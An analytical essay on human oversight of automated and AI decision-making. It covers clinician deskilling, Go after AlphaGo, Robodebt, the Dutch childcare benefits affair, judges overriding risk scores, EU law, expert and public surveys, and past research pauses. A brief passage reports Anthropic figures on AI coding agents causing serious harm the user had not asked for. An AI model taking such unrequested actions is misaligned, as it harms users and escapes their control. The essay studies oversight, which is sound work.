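Direct evidence of lost skill in experienced professionals is scarce. The best-known example is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights suspected adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

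Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After they began using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the AI caused it, about six in every hundred patients examined without the AI went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found before.

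But the AI may not have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have lost the habit of searching hard, which they could perhaps recover quickly.

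The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent. If the AI helped and doctors had only become worse at working alone, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as the original. A change in workload or in the mix of patients could have affected all the examinations and explain at least part of the decline. The study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it is too weak to show how much skill they lose.

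Professional Go players, by contrast, seem to have improved after AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. It used a strong Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than earlier novelties.

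Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings. There was again no comparison group, because strong programs became available to professionals everywhere within a few years. But a rise after more than six decades of little change is less likely to be a coincidence than a difference between two three-month periods.

Go players study with AI but have to play tournament games alone, so they gain only from what they have learned, whereas the endoscopists used AI while they worked. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in experiments, where people who asked an AI for hints later did better than those who asked for answers. Go audiences also want to watch people play, although machines play better. A bank's customers don't care who judged their loans, so the bank has much less reason to pay for its officers' practice.

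### The missing comparison

Anthropic compared coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. The automatic check may be safer, or people may choose manual approval when they are working on something dangerous, such as a database with live customer records. Telling these explanations apart would require assigning users at random to manual approval or the automatic check.

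A hospital group could do something similar by introducing AI at some centres a year before others, in random order, and regularly testing every doctor without it. If unaided detection fell only at the centres that had the AI, workload and season would be much less plausible explanations. This test would still measure only skill, and not whether people could get AI to work towards something different. Existing records contain almost no evidence on that question, since they mostly cover people who keep asking AI for the same kinds of things.

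Such comparisons are becoming harder to make. In early 2025 METR randomly decided whether experienced software developers could use AI on each task, and found that tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could. When it repeated the study later that year, more developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI. METR (2026) believes that AI now speeds developers up, but considers its new data only very weak evidence of how much. The developers who relied most on AI were probably the least willing to work without it, so the study would have lost the people whose work without AI was most important to measure.

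## Government cases in which people were supposed to check the machine

Unlike most companies that use AI, some governments have had to take decisions back from automated systems that harmed large numbers of people. Official inquiries established who had the formal authority to intervene, whether they used it, and how long it took to undo the systems' decisions.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran in various forms from 2015 to 2019. Software compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year. It then charged the person for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit they had received.

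Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. If her employer had given the whole year as her period of employment, the software would spread her earnings evenly across it, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that she owed money. By law, her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

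The welfare department had compared such data for years, but only to pick out files for a compliance officer, who would contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016 the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would respond online. Pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people would make contact. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of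 them during the main automated phase.

Many people did have authority over the scheme as a whole. In late 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and claimed that no new legislation was needed. By January 2017 the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. Ministers defended the scheme, and the Ombudsman, whose report the department had helped to shape, concluded that the debts were accurate given the available information. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said that averaging was unlawful, and nobody acted on the advice.

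Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019 and forced the government to stop. The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt, and in November 2019 the responsible minister ended the practice, nearly three years after the errors had become public. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some had gone hungry or died by suicide. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants in June 2026, and that the total cost to the government is above A$2.4 billion.

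Australia had the skilled staff, the older procedure and the legal power needed to take the decision back, but its ministers did not want to. They had plenty of effective influence, and for years the software did roughly what they wanted. Benefit recipients and the officers who used to check the files lost influence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and reclaims it from parents who turn out not to qualify. From 2013 to 2019 it used a model that gave applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to an official for review. But Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official got no information about why an application had scored high. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the administration's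 use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

Much of the harm came from rules that people applied without any machine. Officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. It is therefore hard to say how many families would have avoided this harm without the model.

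The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in 2017, but most parents waited years longer. A lawyer who represented some of them, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament gradually forced the facts out. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. An early estimate of about 26,000 affected parents later rose.

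### When nothing looks wrong

In both cases, people with formal authority failed to use it for years, but the cases fit poorly with the concern about reliable machines. Robodebt was unreliable, and its victims could see it was wrong because they knew when they had been out of work. Their complaints led to newspaper stories, tribunal rulings and lawsuits. The Dutch parents likewise knew they had not committed fraud.

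Suppose instead that Robodebt had used exact fortnightly pay records and that every debt had been correct. The tribunal would have upheld the debts, and the two court cases would probably never have begun. But the commission also doubted whether many of the real debts were large enough to justify disrupting people's lives years later, and that criticism would still apply. Some debts may have cost more to recover than they brought in. A more accurate system would have let the government pursue the same questionable aim with much less opposition.

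A newer Australian dispute is partly about such an aim. Since November 2025 an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool has set the level of government-funded care that older people receive at home. An assessor collects information about the person's health and circumstances but cannot change the result, even if she thinks it is wrong, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Officials known as delegates formally make the decision, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) says they must follow the prescribed method. In the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the assessors' power to override the tool, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The Robodebt commission had finished its work less than a year earlier.

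By early June 2026 people had requested 989 reviews, compared with 170 in all of the last financial year under the old system. Reviewers had changed the result in 132 cases and upheld it in 92, and people had withdrawn 215 requests. The tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed care. The minister maintained that it was working as intended, but the intended design may have given urgency too little weight. The Ombudsman found in October that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to offer reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027. The Senate has voted to restore the override, as Aged Care Insite reports in *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

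So people can object quickly to a machine's standard as well as to its mistakes. But in this case they had help from assessors who remembered using their own judgement and openly disagreed with the tool. Assessors who have only ever entered data might not notice anything wrong.

### Judges who overrule the score

American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often see a score that estimates how likely he is to miss court or be arrested again. They don't have to follow it, and many don't. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult such a score and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges departed from this default more often than not. Releases rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

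These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated this using differences between judges. They found that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

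*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites studies from several jurisdictions in which judges frequently overruled recommendations to release people. The judges were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. An override that looks inaccurate is not always wrong, because a judge may reasonably weigh things the score leaves out, such as whether a defendant will lose his job if jailed. But this does not explain why judges would treat defendants with the same score differently by race.

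The judges kept their influence, but partly by reducing that of Kentucky's legislators, who had wanted more people released. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the people who choose an algorithm and its aims from those who make the final decision in each case. If nothing constrains the people making the final decisions, those who chose the algorithm have no control over the outcome.

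Even a tight limit on overrides may not be enough. For example, an employment service's algorithm might assign 1,000 training places among 10,000 job seekers, with half the places going to women. If caseworkers could change only 5 per cent of the decisions, they could still change 500. Moving a place from a woman to a man changes two decisions, so they could make 250 such swaps and halve the number of women in training. Human overrides can therefore reduce the influence of an elected government as well as that of a machine.

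### Green's case against oversight policies

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They included 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial American uses (risk scores in criminal justice and a child-welfare screening tool). He sorted them by their main requirement. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that a person must have discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He then compared each requirement with research on how people use algorithms.

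Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the policies require. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve them without looking. People with real discretion are bad at judging when to depart from the algorithm. None of the policies define meaningful involvement, and the explanations meant to support it can make people trust wrong answers more. Green did not draw a systematic sample of policies or calculate an average effect, and he mentions one exception, in which child-welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. But his conclusion broadly fits the later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people mostly improve on a machine when they are better than it at the task.

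Green's second objection is that oversight policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that if a score must never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

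He would instead make institutions justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the software was. For other uses, whether people or the algorithm decided would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision requires. A trustworthy algorithm could make most routine decisions alone, while people would decide alone if the algorithm was untrustworthy and the decision called for a lot of discretion. In between, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only after experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, showed that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of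 Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology.

A public justification of Robodebt would have had to mention averaging, and that might have stopped the scheme before it began. But officials who misled Cabinet might also have misled the public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing government algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. These measures would make Green's proposal harder to evade. His proposal helps less if the public approved a reliable system years ago and now wants to use it for something else, unless the agency has to seek approval again.

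### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent, generally with safeguards such as the right to human review. An agency with a system like the Dutch one could argue that Article 22 does not apply because an official looks at each flagged application. The CJEU's ruling on the SCHUFA credit score weakened this argument for cases in which the official relies heavily on the system's score.

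Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by regulating how companies design high-risk systems, which include many that assess people for benefits or credit. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, although Green cites research in which training did not eliminate that tendency. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for systems like these, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

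### Appeal and accountability

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of Green's evidence and still want a person involved. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as part of the system that holds organisations accountable, as well as a way to catch errors. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020), which draws on workshops with 60 people in four countries, identifies a quality it calls negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. Some Robodebt victims could not produce old payslips because their employers had gone out of business. Under the earlier procedure, a compliance officer could have listened to them and looked for other evidence, which is valuable even if officers make as many mistakes as the software.

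But the person must be able to change the result. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, and Green thinks this lets agencies blame junior staff. A minister can also use the human check to deflect criticism. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that when critics compared automated assessments in Australia's disability scheme to Robodebt, Bill Shorten replied that the process kept a human in the loop who could modify people's plans. Whether this was a good answer depends on how often staff changed plans and whether they were right to.

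Robodebt offers some support for the defenders, because human judgement worked on appeal. Tribunal members saw the flaw and cancelled the debts that came before them. But they had no power to stop the scheme, and few victims understood their debts well enough to appeal. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes. Appeals are also least useful when a machine applies a bad rule correctly, because a reviewer bound by the same rule has to uphold the decision. Someone with the power to change the rule then has to want to change it, and victims have no errors to publicise to put pressure on them.

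## What experts, companies and the public expect

When a machine makes no errors that could cause a scandal, pressure to change the rule it follows has to come from people who are worried for some other reason. Surveys can show how many people worry about losing influence, how they rank this worry against others, and what they want governments to do. They are a poor way to find out whether people's influence is falling, because people can lose influence without noticing or fear a loss that never happens.

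### Who will be in control in 2035

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists whether AI systems in 2035 would be "designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes (Anderson and Rainie, *The Future of Human Agency*, 2023).

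These percentages describe only the 540 respondents. The organisers invited people from a database of experts and counted whoever answered, so the sample was not random and has no calculable margin of error. Respondents also answered before ChatGPT was released, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report*, although many already assumed that systems like it would be part of daily life within a decade.

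The pessimists expected the companies and governments that own the systems to have little incentive to give users control. They also thought that people value convenience and mostly ignore the controls they already have, and that the technology is too complex for users to direct. Their main reasons had little to do with fear of machines turning on their makers. The optimists replied that people have always adapted their tools to their needs, helped by laws and new social norms, and that companies will offer control because customers demand it. Some of the optimists hardly qualify as such, because they expected people to have more control in some settings and less in others.

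The optimists' market argument resembles Burck's 1964 claim that competition would stop companies from leaving their judgement to machines. It has the same weakness, since customers may prefer a machine that gets things right. Paul Jones, a retired professor of information science, said that people can override the default settings in internet searches, but "all evidence shows they don't". The question was about design, so someone who expected every system in 2035 to have an excellent override that nobody used could truthfully have answered yes. It therefore measured expectations about formal authority better than expectations about effective influence.

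Some respondents disputed the question's assumptions. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University expected people to ask which humans are in control, and whether anyone will hold them accountable. In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, Marcus Foth argued that, given the state of humanity and the planet, it would be "absolutely a good thing" if the humans now in control no longer made the decisions in 2035. But removing today's decision-makers would help only if their replacements did better. Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, doubted that machines would replace today's decision-makers at all, arguing that an AI system will always work for someone other than the user.

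The computer scientist Raymond Perrault wrote that human control matters more when a system is more likely to be wrong and when a bad decision would have worse consequences. This is sensible advice about errors, but it gives people less reason to keep control as machines become more reliable.

Elon University has since run similar exercises without Pew. In early 2025 it asked more than 300 experts how AI would affect 12 human traits by 2035. They expected mostly negative change in nine, including people's sense of agency (Elon University, *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, 2025). For the latest round, the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts between December 2025 and February 2026. Fewer than one in ten (386) took part, and 82 per cent of those who did expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives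 and in society within ten years. People who worry about AI may be more willing than others to answer such an invitation.

### How experts rank the loss of agency

People can believe that AI will weaken human control and still think other dangers deserve more attention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

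One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covered people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control, so that people might feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their lives, or become mentally enfeebled. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carried on as before, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

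Experts rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the five most severe risks. Loss of agency was not in that top five, or in the top five when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first on the second list, chosen by 26.8 per cent. On average, the experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with precautions.

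The severity scale probably worked against loss of agency, because its ten kinds of harm included deaths, financial loss and damage to democratic norms but not a general loss of people's ability to change course. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the upper thresholds than a gradual social change. Five years is also a short time for such a change to happen. One expert put loss of agency among their top three concerns because they expected people to neglect it until 2030, even though the best chance of preventing the worst outcomes might come before then. This expert feared that by the time anyone wanted to switch the systems off, society would depend on them too heavily to do so.

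The categories also overlap. Concentration of power ranked near the top of both lists, and it is one of the main ways most people could lose influence. An expert worried about a handful of companies making everyone's decisions could reasonably have chosen either risk.

Experts ranked a related risk, over-reliance and unsafe use, eighth among their top concerns but twentieth for severity. The gap may reflect who answered as well as what they were asked, because any expert could choose the risk as a top concern, but only those who claimed relevant knowledge rated its severity.

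The experts mostly held developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies responsible for dealing with the risks. They considered users and the affected public the most vulnerable, but gave them at most moderate responsibility. Their written comments on loss of agency varied more. One expert held users primarily responsible, because they choose what to delegate and can learn to do it carefully. Another raised developers to the highest level of responsibility, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep before any user makes a choice. Most of the evidence from daily use supports the second view. Approval fatigue, for example, comes partly from the software's design.

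### What large companies acknowledge

Hardly any of the largest companies that use AI to make decisions warn about this risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 annual reports, policies and other public documents from the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They looked for statements that recognised any of the same 24 risks, using a language model to classify passages and people to check the results.

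| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it | Estimated share of the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% |

All four companies that acknowledged loss of agency were in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and media. None of the randomly sampled smaller companies did, which is why the estimate for the top 1,000 is so low. The true share could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample.

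A company may discuss a risk privately without mentioning it in its annual report, or mention it and do nothing about it. But companies tend to report the risks that threaten their own finances, such as discrimination, which can lead to lawsuits, and cyberattacks, which can stop production. If a bank's customers lose influence over lending decisions while the software works well, the bank may lose nothing, so its investors have little reason to ask about it. Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report on a standard set of risks, with additions for their sector and their role in developing or using AI. Such a rule could require a bank to say which decisions it has handed over to software, and would be even more useful if the bank also had to say whether its staff could take them back.

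### What the public expects, and for whom

American adults are pessimistic about what AI will do to people in general. In July 2025 the polling company SSRS surveyed 1,005 of them for Elon University, using a panel recruited by random sampling. The poll has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, while the expert canvassings have no meaningful margin of error. For each of 12 human capacities, including agency and decision-making, more people expected AI to do harm than good by 2035. The public was considerably more negative than the experts about decision-making, and more likely to say it didn't know, according to Elon University's *Poll*.

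In 2026 nearly two-thirds of American adults thought AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026). The survey asked a different question from the earlier poll, so the two results don't show an increase. Its figure also combines purpose, agency and thinking, so it doesn't measure how many people fear losing control.

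People are much more positive about AI when asked about themselves than when asked about people in general. In a January 2025 survey by the same centre, half of language model users said the models had improved their ability to learn new skills. Six months later, the public expected AI to harm people's capacity to learn. The January figure covers only users, who presumably like AI more than other people do, but the 2026 survey also found that daily users were satisfied with AI while Americans as a whole expected it to weaken people.

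Both answers could be right, since a student may learn more with a chatbot while most of her classmates use it to avoid learning. People may also be misjudging themselves, as in the experiments where a faulty chatbot made participants more confident, or repeating what they have read about everybody else. Poll results are consistent with all three explanations, so neither answer is a reliable measure of what AI has done to people.

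People who worry about AI's effect on human agency do not necessarily support slowing it down. In May 2026, 27 per cent of American internet users reported significant emotional or social interactions with language models, and some would be unhappy to lose them. Such a person could believe that AI is bad for human agency and still oppose any measure that took away her own assistant. Her answer to a poll would depend heavily on what she was asked to give up. "Should companies slow down until AI is safe?" mentions no drawback to a delay, while "Should companies slow down if this delays new medicines?" does. A large majority in favour of the first would be weak evidence of support for a pause with real drawbacks.

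### How far to trust the forecasts

Nobody can check the Pew and Elon canvassing until 2035, and even then people will disagree about what counts as being easily in control, but some of the respondents' more specific predictions can already be tested. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, expected laws within a decade that set high standards for human oversight. The European Union has passed such a law but postponed the relevant rules, so he was right about the legislation but may have been optimistic about its force. The consultant Jon Lebkowsky thought AI would always be limited in its grasp of tone and nuance, which is hard to maintain now that so many people confide in it. He also expected that AI would not completely take over consequential decisions about life and health, but Australia's aged care tool already comes close, because human assessors cannot change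 its results.

Three predictions from hundreds of answers are not a fair test of the group, but they fit the longer record, in which knowledgeable people have both overestimated and underestimated machines. Herbert Simon expected too much of chess computers, and Arthur Samuel expected too little of later machines.

Forecasts of catastrophe call for further caution because, as Saeri and colleagues note, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Their own panel of specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the same date. However, one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, whereas their Delphi study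 also counted a loss of $100 billion. One of its experts observed that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year would reach that threshold if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Much of the difference between the forecasts may therefore come from how they define catastrophe.

Surveys could measure influence better if they asked people what they have experienced as well as what they expect. They could ask whether people had tried to change an automated decision in the past year, whether a person with the power to change it had looked at their case, and what happened. If a new random sample answered the same questions every year, a fall in the share of challenges that succeeded would be some evidence of declining influence, unless the decisions being challenged had become more accurate. That share would still leave out people who had stopped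 trying.

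## What earlier pauses in science and technology achieved

A technology is easiest to change before anyone depends on it, but at that stage nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time people know the effects, whole industries have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city in 1900 could have kept cars out of its centre with a by-law, but nobody knew that cars would cause smog. By 1970 everyone knew, but half the city needed a car to get to work. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

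A pause is one way to try to escape the dilemma, by keeping a technology at the early stage while people learn more about it. This can work only if they can learn something useful without developing the technology further. Scientists and governments have tried pauses with genetic engineering, dangerous viruses and nuclear weapons, and in 2023 thousands of people called for one on AI.

### Recombinant DNA

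In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning experiments with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how a colleague telephoned Berg in 1971, worried that the virus's genes could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work.

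Three years later, Berg chaired a committee that asked scientists worldwide to hold back too. Its letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), had 11 signatories and listed two types of experiment to defer. One type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories conceded that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that deferring the experiments would delay worthwhile research. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when the pause would be reviewed.

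Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalled that the moratorium was "universally observed", although it dismayed many scientists. Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small, and a scientist who broke the pause could hardly have published the results. Most of the research also depended on money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

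In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with 16 journalists present. The scientists had very little data about the risks. They concluded that most experiments should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). At the lowest level, scientists wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out. A few experiments, such as those with toxin genes, stayed on hold. The participants also realised they could use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, the NIH guidelines of July 1976 required strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive.

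Towns, states and Congress argued over the research for about five years after the conference, but Congress never passed a law to restrict it. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health from them.

The pause gave scientists time to find a way to continue the research while limiting the damage if it proved dangerous. It did not establish whether the research was safe, because nearly all the evidence of safety came from doing the research. Continuing within such limits partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma, but it requires a technology that people can keep contained while they learn about it.

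Berg doubted that anyone could repeat Asilomar's success with later controversies. In 1974 the researchers themselves had raised the alarm, and they reached agreement before a determined opposition could form. He thought that newer disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells, involved too much money and too many conflicts of values. Asilomar had largely avoided such conflicts by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and critics faulted it for those omissions.

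### Viruses that could cause a pandemic

In 2011 two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the pauses that followed.

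In January 2012 the two teams' lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to stop, for 60 days, any work that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, but the pause lasted a year. During that time, a US advisory board that had wanted to keep some details of the two studies secret recommended publishing both in full. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that the work should restart. Governments had not agreed on how much laboratory security the work required. Dutch advisers considered an enhanced version of the second-highest level adequate, while Canada required the highest. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, about a month before the US health department issued rules on which of these experiments it would fund.

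In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the White House announced the next pause. The government stopped funding experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, though agencies could make exceptions for urgent work. The health department resumed funding in December 2017, after two symposia, a commissioned risk-benefit analysis and a report from the advisory board. Officials outside the funding agency then had to review each proposal. Among other things, they had to consider whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, since there is little benefit in studying a pathogen that would not otherwise exist.

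Only four projects went through this review in seven years. Yet when a survey asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might create such pathogens, 63 of 361 said yes. Either they misunderstood the definition or most of this research was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. Definitions had also caused trouble during the pause. NIH decided that a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside it, and a senator was still arguing with officials about similar questions in 2021. (NIH says that the viruses in that project differed too much from the one behind COVID-19 to have produced it.)

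In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that they suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A policy the White House approved in July 2026 keeps those projects suspended and bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including recreating extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus. The ban was due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, and does not yet cover privately funded work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials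 interpret it.

### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and fear of the fallout spread around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the three countries stopped, using declassified papers. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two did the same. All three held last-minute tests that autumn, and the moratorium then lasted until September 1961. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960.

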